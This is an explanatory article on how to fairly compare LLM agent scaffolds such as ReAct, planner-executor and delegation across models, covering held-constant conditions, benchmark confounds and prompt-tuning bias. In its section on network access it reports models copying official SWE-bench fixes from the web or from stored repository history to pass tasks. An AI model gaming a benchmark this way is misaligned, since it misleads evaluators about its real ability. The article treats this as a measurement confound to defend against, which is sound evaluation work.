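# Comparing LLM agent scaffolds across frontier models: how to make the comparison fair

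## Agent scaffolds and the three designs compared

An agent scaffold is the software around a large language model that lets the model carry out a task instead of only answering a message. On its own, the language model (the *base model*) takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a web page or run a calculation. It also keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the earlier conversation if a second answer is to take account of the first.

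The scaffold does that and adds four things. It supplies prompts, the standing instructions that tell the model its job. It supplies tools, such as a web search or a Python interpreter, and runs them when the model writes a request, then returns the output. It manages the context, meaning the text that goes into each call, and shortens the history when it outgrows the model's limit. It also has a stopping rule. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues add that a scaffold may handle majority voting, self-critique steps and calls to other models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that smaller choices matter too, since one scaffold may repair or retry a malformed tool request that another rejects, so the same attempted action can succeed in one and fail in the other.

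Sources use "scaffold" and "harness" loosely for the same thing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both words together and distinguishes them from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that hands out tasks and grades the results. A *production harness* is a complete scaffold that people use as a product or maintained tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A *system* is one base model, at one reasoning-effort setting, in one scaffold, and a benchmark score always measures a system. How much of the score the scaffold accounts for is unsettled. Starace (2026) measured gaps of up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds on a single model in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, though the tools also differed.

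Comparisons of agent scaffolds often include the ReAct loop, the planner-executor and delegation. A question reprinted in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) shows how these three designs differ. It asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need, at his record pace, to run the distance from the Earth to the Moon at its closest approach, using the minimum perigee (the nearest point of the orbit) on Wikipedia's page for the Moon. That distance is about 356,400 kilometres and the pace is about 21 kilometres an hour, so the answer is 17. An agent that uses the Moon's average distance instead, about 384,400 kilometres, gets 18. We trace this error through each design because 18 also looks plausible.

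### The ReAct loop

In a ReAct loop, a single agent alternates reasoning, a tool call and reading the result until it answers. On the Moon question a trial might go like this:

1. The first call receives the instructions, the tool descriptions and the question. The model writes that it needs a distance and a speed, and requests the Wikipedia page. The scaffold fetches the page and adds the text to the history.
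2. The second call receives all of that, page included. The model notes the distance and requests a search for Kipchoge's record.
3. The third call receives everything so far plus the search results, and the model requests a short calculation.
4. The fourth call also receives the output of the calculation, and the model submits its answer.

Suppose the model mistakenly notes the average distance in step 2. The page and the words "minimum perigee" are still in its context at steps 3 and 4, so it could catch the error at either step. But the scaffold doesn't make it recheck, and nothing else reviews the answer before the model submits it.

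When every call carries the whole history, the total input grows faster than the number of calls. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this growth. If the fixed prompt has length *p*, each step adds text of length *s*, and the agent makes *k* calls, the total input is *kp* + *sk*(*k* − 1)/2. The four calls above use 4*p* + 6*s* of input, and twenty calls would use 20*p* + 190*s*.

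*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design, which treats a line of reasoning as another kind of action. Reasoning changes nothing in the outside world but stays in the context for later steps. Yao and colleagues gave the model PaLM-540B a few hand-written examples and three Wikipedia actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish. ReAct scored higher than reasoning without tools on a fact-checking benchmark (60.9% against 56.3%) but lower on HotpotQA (27.4% against 29.4%), where questions need several Wikipedia passages. In a sample of ReAct's HotpotQA failures, Yao and colleagues attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

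Researchers disagree about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success on household-task games to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems, not to interleaving reasoning with action. Neither the original result nor this one transfers easily to current models, which usually run the loop without worked examples.

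Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a current version of ReAct. According to its documentation page, *ReAct Agent*, the default prompt asks for some reasoning before each action, and the trial ends when the model calls a special submit tool. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the scaffold sends a message telling it to carry on or submit. Other implementations end the trial there, so a missed submission counts as a failure. When the context fills up, Inspect's loop stops by default, but a user can have it trim or summarise the history instead. Two scaffolds called ReAct can therefore behave quite differently on a long task. UK AISI nonetheless recommends the ReAct loop as the baseline for any more complex agent, and remarks that hand-tuning something better across varied tasks is surprisingly hard.

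### The planner-executor

A planner-executor writes a plan before acting, then carries it out in a separate phase. In Starace's version, the same base model does both. The planner has no tools and is instructed to write a detailed bulleted plan that restates the answer format, without answering the question. The executor has the tools and starts from a fresh prompt that includes the plan.

For the Moon question, the planning call might produce four lines: find the minimum perigee on the Wikipedia page, find the record time, divide distance by speed, and give the result in thousands of hours as a bare number. The executor then makes about four calls, for a total of five, in which the model reasons, acts and reads results much as it does in the ReAct loop. The design differs from ReAct in forcing the model to plan first and then giving execution a clean start.

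The planning step can help or hurt. A plan to find the Moon's "minimum perigee, not average distance" prevents the executor from using the wrong distance. But if the plan is only to "find the distance to the Moon", it omits "minimum", and an executor told to follow the plan is less likely to return to the question. The planner also cannot check anything, so if it writes down an outdated record time from memory, the executor receives the wrong time as part of its instructions.

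Xu and colleagues built a stricter form, in which the planner writes the whole chain of tool requests before seeing any result. It uses placeholders for values it does not know yet, so it can label a distance E1 and a pace E2, then request E1 divided by E2. Workers fill in the placeholders, and a final "solver" call receives the plan and the evidence together. This avoids resending the history at each step, but a wrong E1 goes straight into the calculation, and the solver call is the first that could catch the error. Xu and colleagues found that telling the solver to treat the evidence "with caution" improved results, which suggests that the solver sometimes compensated for earlier mistakes.

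Plan-first prompting began without tools. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual instruction to think step by step with one to devise a plan and then carry it out, all within one answer. On six sets of maths problems, this raised GPT-3's average from 70.4% to 72.9%, and more detailed instructions raised it to 76.7%. The same month, LangChain, a company that makes agent software, applied the idea to agents in *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023). LangChain was concerned that prompts kept growing as tasks became harder, so it gave each step of the plan to a small ReAct-style agent. Its first version never revisited the plan, which LangChain listed as something to fix. A scaffold that replans after each step is closer to a ReAct loop.

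### Delegation

Delegation splits a task among several model calls or agents with separate roles or contexts. Starace's example uses one base model in three roles. A planner without tools writes a short list of next steps. An actor with tools follows the latest plan and is told to build on earlier findings and not to repeat what failed. A rater reviews the actor's answer and either accepts it as done or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again.

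If all goes well, the Moon question takes about six calls: one for the planner, four for the actor, and one for the rater. If the rater rejects the answer, there is another round.

Only the rater in these three designs forces a second look at a finished answer. How much it can catch depends on what the scaffold puts into its context. If it is given only the question and the answer 18, it has little reason to reject a well-formed, plausible number. If it is also given the actor's tool results, it can check the number against the page. But it runs on the same base model as the actor, so it may misread the page for the same reason. It can also reject a correct answer of 17, and the actor may then replace it with a wrong one.

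Delegating scaffolds vary a great deal in what they pass to each agent. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* describes two arrangements. In a handoff, the second agent receives the conversation so far and adds its own messages to it. When a scaffold instead offers an agent as a tool, that agent receives a single string of text and returns only its last message. If a search agent used this way reports "384,400 km", its supervisor receives the number but no page to check it against. This isolation keeps the supervisor's context short, but it also hides mistakes.

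Multi-agent scaffolds became popular in 2023. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) names CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen as the early systems. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for expecting conversations between agents to work: chat models can use feedback, differently configured agents can combine their strengths, and models do better on complex tasks when those tasks are broken into simpler ones. The pattern is still in use. Anthropic has described a planner, a generator and an evaluator working together in coding sessions that last several hours.

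### How current models blur the designs

In 2022 a scaffold had to use the prompt to get almost everything from the model, including its reasoning, its plan and the exact wording of a tool request. Current models reason internally before they answer, at an effort level the user can set, and they call tools natively. Zhu and colleagues explain that a provider's interface may return a tool call as a structured object, so the scaffold doesn't have to extract it from the model's text. DSPy's *ReAct and ReActV2* shows the change in one software library, whose older ReAct agent made one tool call per turn and whose newer one can make several. The first model call in a modern ReAct loop may therefore contain a complete plan, even though the code has no planner.

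Scaffolds can also let the model launch subagents. UK AISI's *Deep Agent* is a ReAct agent with a to-do list, a memory and a tool for launching subagents. UK AISI based this design partly on Claude Code and on Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The model decides when to delegate. By default, each subagent starts with only its task prompt and returns only a summary.

It is safest to read the three names as descriptions of what the software enforces. A planner-executor requires a written plan before any tool call, and the planner-actor-rater scaffold requires a review. A ReAct loop requires neither but permits both if the model has the right tools. With a strong reasoning model, comparing the three mostly tests whether it helps to impose a procedure the model could have chosen itself. Starace ran all five models with reasoning switched off, which makes the contrast clearer but leaves open how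 much of it would remain with reasoning on. UK AISI reports no difference in performance between its ReAct agent, Deep Agent and Claude Code on shorter but still difficult benchmarks, though it gives no figures.

### Benchmarks and units

Three benchmarks supply much of the evidence on scaffolds.

**GAIA**, the source of the Moon question, has 466 questions that require reasoning, web browsing and other tools. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues introduced it in *GAIA* (2023), where people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The questions have three levels of difficulty, and the best systems in Starace's study scored about 85% on the first two.

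**SWE-bench Verified** gives an agent a problem reported on GitHub for a popular Python project. The agent succeeds if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. According to Anthropic, the best scores are above 80%.

**Terminal-Bench** consists of technical command-line tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with its own isolated environment and tests that check the outcome. The benchmark comes with a reference agent, Terminus 2, which *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes as a ReAct-style loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal.

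A *trial* is one attempt by one system at one task. A *run* is one pass of a system through the whole task set, and the *pass rate* is the share of trials that succeed. Differences in pass rate are given in percentage *points*, so a rise from 60% to 66% is six points, though it is a 10% relative increase. Starace's design combined five models with three scaffolds to make fifteen systems, and each system attempted 139 questions three times. That makes three runs per system and 6,255 trials in total. Starace calls each trial a run, so comparing numbers of runs across sources requires checking what "run" means in each.

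## What is being compared and what must be held constant

A difference between two agent scores can support the conclusion that one loop design beats another, that one base model beats another, or that one complete system is better to use. Each conclusion needs its own experiment because each requires different things to be held constant.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. The four-point gap is evidence about the models if both ran in the same scaffold. If each ran in an agent optimised for it, the gap is evidence about two systems, and readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of it comes from the models. They call the thing being compared the *candidate*. Whatever belongs to the candidate may differ, but everything else must match unless the evaluator varies it on purpose and reports doing so.

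| Question | What differs | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Which loop design is better? | The order of the model calls and the instructions that produce it | Base model and settings, tools, limits, trimming rules, machine, network, tasks, grading |
| Which base model is better? | The base model | The whole scaffold, and all the conditions around it |
| Which complete system should someone use? | The model, the scaffold and whatever else the developers chose | Tasks, grading, resource budget, access and safety rules |

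Zhu and colleagues discuss the second and third questions. The same logic applies to the first, but the candidate is smaller. When a researcher compares a ReAct loop with a planner-executor, a web search tool is not part of the candidate, so both designs should have the same one.

Context handling and stopping rules can't all be held constant, because they are part of what distinguishes the designs being compared. A planner-executor builds context differently from a ReAct loop because its executor starts from a fresh prompt, and it stops differently because its planning phase needs its own stopping rule. The realistic aim is to hold constant whatever the designs don't require to differ, such as the length at which the scaffold starts trimming the history.

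Many of the large comparisons of 2026 don't attempt this. They each run one base model in several production harnesses, which answers the third question for that model. If Claude Code beats OpenCode by five points, the result is useful to people who use that model. But the two products differ in prompts, tools, trimming and much else, so nobody can attribute the gap to planning or any other single feature.

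For the second question, Zhu and colleagues recommend running every model in one shared scaffold, and they accept that the answer then holds only under that scaffold. They advise against using a production harness by default, because its developers may have built it around one model, and swapping in another may measure compatibility with the product. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says, by contrast, that assessing what frontier models can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. It adds that either choice involves trade-offs in reproducibility and engineering effort.

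Giving every model the same scaffold is also not enough for a fair comparison if the scaffold performs the task itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own benchmark, in which an agent must fetch pages of trade records, remove duplicates and recover from faults. The original scaffold handled all of these steps. Two frontier models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those decisions to the model and graded the submitted records against the true ones. With both changes, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. Either change alone did not separate the models.

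For the third question, each candidate uses its own prompts, tools and memory, and the evaluator fixes only the external rules. Zhu and colleagues propose separate leaderboard tracks for models and systems, so a better scaffold earns credit on the systems track without being mistaken for a better model. Their scheme also allows robustness tests, which rerun one candidate under changed conditions. How to interpret these tests again depends on what the candidate includes. A new prompt is a changed condition for a model, but it creates a new candidate if the prompt is part of the system being tested.

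### The grid of scaffolds and models

To study scaffolds on several models, a researcher runs every scaffold with every model on the same tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, treat a grid of two models by two scaffolds as the minimum. Here is an invented one, with pass rates in percent:

| | ReAct loop | Planner-executor | Effect of planning |
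|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Average | 65 | 68 | +3 |

The *average scaffold effect* is the mean of the two effects, (10 − 4)/2 = 3 points. The *interaction* is the difference between them, 10 − (−4) = 14 points. The interaction would be zero if planning helped both models equally.

Planning raises model 1's score from 60 to 70 and lowers model 2's from 70 to 66, so the average gain of 3 points describes neither model. Which model is better depends on the scaffold, since model 2 leads by 10 points under ReAct and model 1 leads by 4 under planning. The best systems, model 1 with planning and model 2 with ReAct, tie at 70, and a buyer would choose between them on cost. Someone who had tested only one model would have recommended planning if it was model 1 and advised against it if it was model 2.

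The 14-point interaction is also a less precise estimate than the 3-point average effect. If the errors in the two effects are independent, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average, because only averaging halves the combined error.

For larger grids, which have no single difference to take, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) computes a residual for each cell. The residual is the cell's score minus its model's average, minus its scaffold's average, plus the average of the whole grid. Model 1 with planning scores 70 − 65 − 68 + 66.5 = 3.5 points more than the two averages predict. The other three cells also deviate by 3.5 points, up or down, a quarter of the 14-point difference.

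Harness-Bench tests seven production scaffolds with ten base models on 274 general work tasks, giving partial credit for incomplete work. No scaffold led on all ten models. For nine of them, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Calculated from the published scores, Qwen's result in Goose is about 24 points below what the averages predict. Each score comes from a single run, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

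In the same study, Yao, Tan and colleagues estimated how much a user gains by choosing a scaffold to suit each model. They picked the best scaffold for each model on one part of the tasks and tested the choice on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and left the mean score almost unchanged. The gain is modest given how large some individual gaps look.

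Scaffold and model can interact without changing which scaffold ranks first. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran seven scaffolds with three models on 350 coding tasks, three times each, in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, and Hermes Agent came first with every model. Its lead over another scaffold, nanobot, was 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 2.1 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The choice of scaffold also affects some models more than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate varied by 22.5 points across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1's varied by less than one point.

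Zhang, Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that on long tasks, the scaffold often accounts for more of the variation in scores than the model does when comparable frontier models are used. They tested every combination of three models (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) and three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each combination twice. Moving from the simplest scaffold to the fullest added 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

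That ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. They picked models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and built scaffolds that differed widely, from one with no retries or checks to one with self-checking at every step and rollback. They don't claim that the ratio is universal. They also count six reversals of model order out of nine possible, but three of the six depend on a half-point lead in one scaffold, which is one trial in 200. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a benchmark with the opposite result, in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. Whether scaffolds or models affect scores more depends on which ones a researcher compares.

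### What has to match to isolate the loop

Each scaffold first needs a working connection to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues ran the scaffold OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 through two versions of an adapter, the code that hands over the task and collects the answer. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out its change as patch text, which a wrong line number or a missing newline can spoil. The grader could not apply 69.1% of these patches, and OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark's own software extracted the change. Fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply, and OpenClaw solved 71.2%. (These are means of three runs. Liu and Han quote the same comparison as 19.1% and 73.4%.)

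The model and the scaffold were the same both times. A researcher who had connected one scaffold carefully and another hastily could have reported a scaffold effect of about 50 points. Reading a few dozen failed trials from each scaffold before the main runs would expose a fault this large.

Both designs also need the same tools, under the same names, with the same descriptions and error messages. Otherwise the comparison may measure which tool names a model knows. Qwen's low score in Goose is partly due to this problem. In 261 trials that Yao, Tan and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 requests for tools that Goose does not have, 68 of them for a file reader named "read" or "read_file". Qwen made no such mistake in OpenCode, which has a "read" tool. Goose offers a shell instead, which other models used to regain access to text files. The missing tool explains only part of the gap, though,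 because the failed requests occurred in just 33 tasks. In some other tasks, Qwen worked out the key decisions but never wrote a plan to carry them out.

When a comparison covers several models, one tool may need several declarations. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI's strict mode requires a tool definition to mark every parameter as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual schema language. The researcher should fix and publish the rules for translating a tool's definition into each model's format. The tool differences in Starace's GAIA study limit what it can show about loops.

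A cap on steps disadvantages designs that need more calls. In the Moon example, a cap of four calls would let the ReAct loop finish but cut off the other two designs. Scaffolds also count steps differently. Liu and Han set a cap of 300 in each of three production harnesses, but it covered only the main conversation and excluded calls by subagents. A scaffold that delegates can therefore do more work than a single agent under the same cap. A researcher can count every model call towards the cap or set the cap so high that trials rarely reach it. Matching token use or spending is a separate problem.

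Time limits penalise slow steps, whatever the cause. On the models that Liu and Han served from their own machines, Claude Code's steps took about twice as long as the other scaffolds', so they generally gave it twice the time. In one case the gap was wider, with 5,760 seconds for OpenCode and 36,000 for Claude Code. When they reran OpenCode with the longer limit, timeouts fell from 12 to none and passes rose from 31 to 32 out of 89. It took this rerun to show that the mismatch had been harmless.

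The runs being compared must have the same output cap, which limits the length of a single response, and the same rule for what happens when a response hits it. A planner that reasons at length and then writes its whole plan in one response can hit a cap that the shorter turns of a ReAct loop never reach. When that happens, some scaffolds ask the model to continue and others let the trial end, which is how OpenCode lost tasks with one Qwen model.

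Context trimming determines what the model can still see late in a trial. If one scaffold trims the history and another lets it overflow, the second will lose long trials for a reason unrelated to its loop. mini-SWE-agent does not trim, and with Qwen3.8-27B it lost 11 of 45 hard tasks to overflow in one run. Another scaffold passed only 3 of those 11, so the handicap was smaller than 11 tasks. Trimming can also do harm. Yao, Tan and colleagues found that in 38 of 237 inspected trials of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot, the scaffold had replaced tool results with a trimming notice before the model saw them.

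Production harnesses start trimming context at very different lengths. Liu and Han set Claude Code to start at about 78,000 tokens on the Qwen models, as OpenCode did. With its default setting on GLM-5.3-Flash, it started at about 168,000. A comparison of loops should use the same trimming threshold and method for both designs, while letting the planner-executor keep the fresh start that is part of its definition.

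Reasoning effort can alter a scaffold comparison. Liu and Han switched off the internal reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and ran 45 hard tasks twice in each scaffold. mini-SWE-agent lost 11.1 points, while Claude Code and OpenCode gained 2.2 and 3.4. If one scaffold had run with reasoning and another without, the difference would have looked like an effect of the scaffold. Reading the configuration file is not enough to check the effort setting. By testing the server directly, Liu and Han found that its software ignored Claude Code's request for very high effort from the Qwen models.

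Sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, raise the same problem. If one scaffold sets its own temperature and the other uses the provider's default, their answers come from different distributions. Yao, Tan and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 everywhere. Liu and Han sent no sampling settings, so every scaffold got the default. Either policy works for comparing scaffolds on one model. Zhu and colleagues add that for models with public weights, the serving software should match too, because different serving programs can produce different outputs from identical weights and inputs, and a small early difference can change the rest of a trial.

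The API route is the path a request takes to the model. One route may pass through a content filter or a translation layer that another avoids, and the scaffold on the worse route then looks weaker. Claude Code reaches other vendors' models through a compatibility layer, so Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's native interface in all three scaffolds. If the layer had been lowering Claude Code's scores, Claude Code should have led through the native interface. On the 45 hard tasks, it passed 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, against 37 for mini-SWE-agent and 38 for OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, it led by about 2 points, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

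Machine resources can affect an agent's score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting killed a trial's container (its isolated environment) as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the loosest had no limit. Between the strictest and loosest settings, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the pass rate rose by 6 percentage points.

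Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1%, but the pass rate stayed within noise because most of the trials that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory was making tasks easier, because agents could now install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 points.

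Two scaffolds with identical loops could differ by this much if they ran on different clusters. Two scaffolds on the same cluster could also differ by this much if one runs several subagents at once in a container sized for a single agent. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed resource allocation and a separate, higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels agree within noise. Terminal-Bench used this method to calibrate version 4.0. That version gives every task eight hours, a limit that frontier models rarely or never reach. Anthropic also noticed, but did not measure, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API slows down under load. Interleaving the scaffolds' trials spreads this variation across all the scaffolds.

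Network access is the last condition to hold constant, and a mismatch in it can outweigh every other difference. The official fixes for SWE-bench problems are online. Liu and Han audited 439 early trials in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had web access, and the models fetched the fix in 312 of them. Those 312 trials passed 96% of the time, against 71% for trials that never used the network. A scaffold with a web tool would therefore have beaten one without it by copying. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 trials, so the leak also distorts comparisons between models. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked the network.

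Even with the network blocked, an agent may be able to find the fix on its own machine. Zheng and colleagues found that the stored history of many projects contained later versions of the code, including the fixes. After they deleted that history, OpenClaw's pass rate fell by 8 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 5 with Kimi 2.6 and 2 with Qwen 3.6-flash. These figures come from single runs.

### Crashed, truncated and refused trials

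Some trials end without a proper answer, and the researcher has to decide whether to count each one as a failure or exclude it from the denominator. A workable rule is to decide by what ended the trial. If the agent used up its steps, time, context or output allowance, it failed under the rules, and the grader should score whatever it left behind. If a machine broke down or the grader malfunctioned, the outcome is missing, and the researcher should repeat the trial or leave it out. Liu and Han apply this rule, and in their first set of runs they lost at most three of 447 trials per system to machine or grader faults.

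Scoring the work an agent leaves behind, even when its scaffold exits with an error, can change the number of successes. DeepSeek's own command-line scaffold exited with an error in 6 of 45 trials, but it had already produced a working fix in 3 of those 6. A crash in the scaffold's own code counts as a failure if the comparison is between systems that someone might buy. If the comparison is between agent loops, it is better to fix any bug unrelated to the loop's design and rerun every trial the bug could have affected.

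If the model refuses a task, the trial is a failure. But if the provider's filter rejects the request before the model sees it, the rejection is not direct evidence about the model's ability, as Zhu and colleagues point out, and the researcher should log it separately. These rejections may still reflect a real difference between scaffolds if one design's prompts trigger the filter more often. Refusals are not rare on current benchmarks. Together with overlong outputs, they make up most of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose maintainers removed two tasks because of them.

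Even a sensible rule for handling faults gives a biased result when faults affect one scaffold more often. Suppose a ReAct loop and a delegating scaffold would each solve 60 of 100 tasks. The delegating scaffold runs several subagents at once, and ten of its trials run out of memory and crash, on demanding tasks of which it would have solved only two. If those trials are dropped, the delegating scaffold scores 58 out of 90, or 64.4%, and looks 4.4 points better than ReAct. If they are counted as failures, it scores 58% and looks 2 points worse.

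Dropping the same ten tasks for both scaffolds restores the tie, provided the ReAct loop also solved two of them, but the result then covers only the 90 easier tasks. Rerunning the lost trials with enough memory is better. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can report the number of lost trials for each scaffold and the result under both rules. But if the memory limit was a declared part of the benchmark, the ten trials count as failures.

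The choice of which tasks to count can change a conclusion. Liu and Han's biggest gap between scaffolds on their large task set falls from 9.2 points to 4.6 if they drop every task on which either scaffold hit a limit or lost its trial. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 350 tasks would score 70% out of 500 and 73.4% out of 477.

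### Matched and as-shipped comparisons

Strict matching can remove parts that a scaffold needs to work. A delegating scaffold needs a tool for starting subagents, which a plain ReAct loop doesn't have. A coding product may rely on an editing tool that its prompts describe at length. If these tools are removed to make the comparison fair, it tests a damaged version that nobody uses.

A strong model can often work around a missing tool, but researchers can't assume that it will. In separate runs, Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools and the shell from Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal result on the 45 hard tasks each time. Qwen did much worse in Goose, which lacks the file reader that Qwen kept requesting.

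The best reply to the objection is to run both a matched comparison and an as-shipped one. In the matched comparison, the researcher gives each design the common tools plus whatever its definition requires, and lists the extras. In the as-shipped comparison, every system runs as its developers released it, under common external rules. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compares released scaffolds and also removes mechanisms from a laboratory scaffold under controlled conditions. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) runs four configurable scaffolds with each of five models on three benchmarks, then adds vendors' models in the vendors' own scaffolds.

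Liu and Han tested OpenCode both as shipped and with its search program installed in advance, because OpenCode downloads that program at first use, which fails without a network. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the preinstalled version scored 11 points higher on the 45 hard tasks, which are too few to measure such a gap reliably, and about 2 points higher on the larger set. The as-shipped score is the right one for someone who will run OpenCode offline without changing it, but it would be misleading in a comparison of agent loops.

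If a planner-executor beats a ReAct loop when each runs as shipped but ties it when both use the same tools and settings, its advantage probably comes from its default tools or settings, which could be added to the ReAct loop.

Readers can only tell these cases apart if the researcher publishes the configuration, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" that covers execution limits, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. They also want anyone who compares models to either use one specified scaffold for all of them or test every model in each of several scaffolds. They cite examples such as SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude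 Code.

Naming the scaffold helps, but it isn't enough to isolate the scaffold's effect on the score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected leaderboard entries for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI. These are observational data from separate submissions, so without the limits and machine settings behind each entry, nobody can tell how much of the 15.7-point difference is due to the scaffold.

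One objection to comparing scaffolds is that they will stop mattering as models get better at managing their own context and recovering from their own errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in reply that developers have redesigned scaffolds as models improved rather than removing them. The measurements are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% on 391 tasks in Liu and Han's three scaffolds, which supports the objection, though scores that high leave little room for a difference. In *PolyWorkBench*, Claude Opus 4.8's scores varied by 22.5 points across scaffolds, which supports the reply.

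Others would have everyone use one standard scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this for comparing models, but any standard suits some models better than others and hides gains from better scaffolds. They also concede that disclosure may not stop a developer from choosing the scaffold strategically. A company could try ten scaffolds, publish the best score and accurately describe only the winning scaffold in its card. Fixing the scaffold before the runs or reporting all ten would address this.

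## Prompt tuning and the advantage of a scaffold built for one model

A developer who tries ten prompts and publishes the best score gains a similar advantage to one who tries ten scaffolds. Prompt tuning is harder to notice because it mostly happens before the reported runs. A developer may have spent weeks reading a new planner-executor's failed runs and rewording its instructions, while the baseline ReAct loop still has its original prompt.

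Tuning can also favour one base model. If researchers write the prompts while testing on one model and then reuse them on four others, only the first model benefits from the tuning. The results can then look like a scaffold-model interaction in which the scaffold suits that model best.

### How extra tries produce a winner

A *try* here means writing one prompt variant and scoring it on a set of tasks. If *V* is the score of a randomly chosen variant, the expected best score after *n* independent tries is the sum, over all possible scores *v*, of

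*v* [P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(*V* < *v*)ⁿ].

The first term in the brackets is the probability that every try scores *v* or less, and the second is the probability that every try scores less than *v*. Their difference is the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) applied this calculation to the training settings of language models and argued that researchers should report how a result depends on the size of the search behind it.

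Suppose each try at writing a prompt is equally likely to score 50, 52, 54, 56 or 58. One try averages 54. The best of three independent tries averages 56.4, since it scores 50, 52, 54, 56 or 58 with probability 1/125, 7/125, 19/125, 37/125 or 61/125, respectively.

Now suppose two scaffolds both have these five scores, so neither is better. An author who gives one scaffold three tries and the other a single try will report an average lead of 2.4 points. The favoured scaffold comes out ahead 64% of the time, ties 20% of the time and loses 16% of the time. With ten tries its average lead grows to 3.8 points. (The formula lets the same variant come up twice. If the author tests three different variants out of the five, the expected best score is 57.)

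Giving both scaffolds the same number of tries removes this bias, but the winner may still depend on that number. In another invented example, the planner-executor has the same five scores as before, while the ReAct loop is less sensitive to wording and scores 55, 55, 56, 56 and 57.

| Tries for each scaffold | Planner-executor, expected best | ReAct loop, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
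| 3 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 10 | 57.8 | 56.9 |

The ReAct loop is the better choice for someone who will use the first reasonable prompt, but the planner-executor is better for someone who will tune at length. A researcher who reports only the three-try result would call them equal.

### What each remedy favours

Researchers have several ways to make tuning fairer, and each helps some candidates more than others.

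| Remedy | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Leave every scaffold at its defaults | Scaffolds whose developers already tuned them for this model or benchmark |
| Use one minimal prompt for all | Models that need little instruction and work well in a plain shell |
| Give each system the same number of tries | Scaffolds whose scores vary most with wording |
| Run an automatic optimiser with equal budgets | Scaffolds and models that happen to suit the optimiser |
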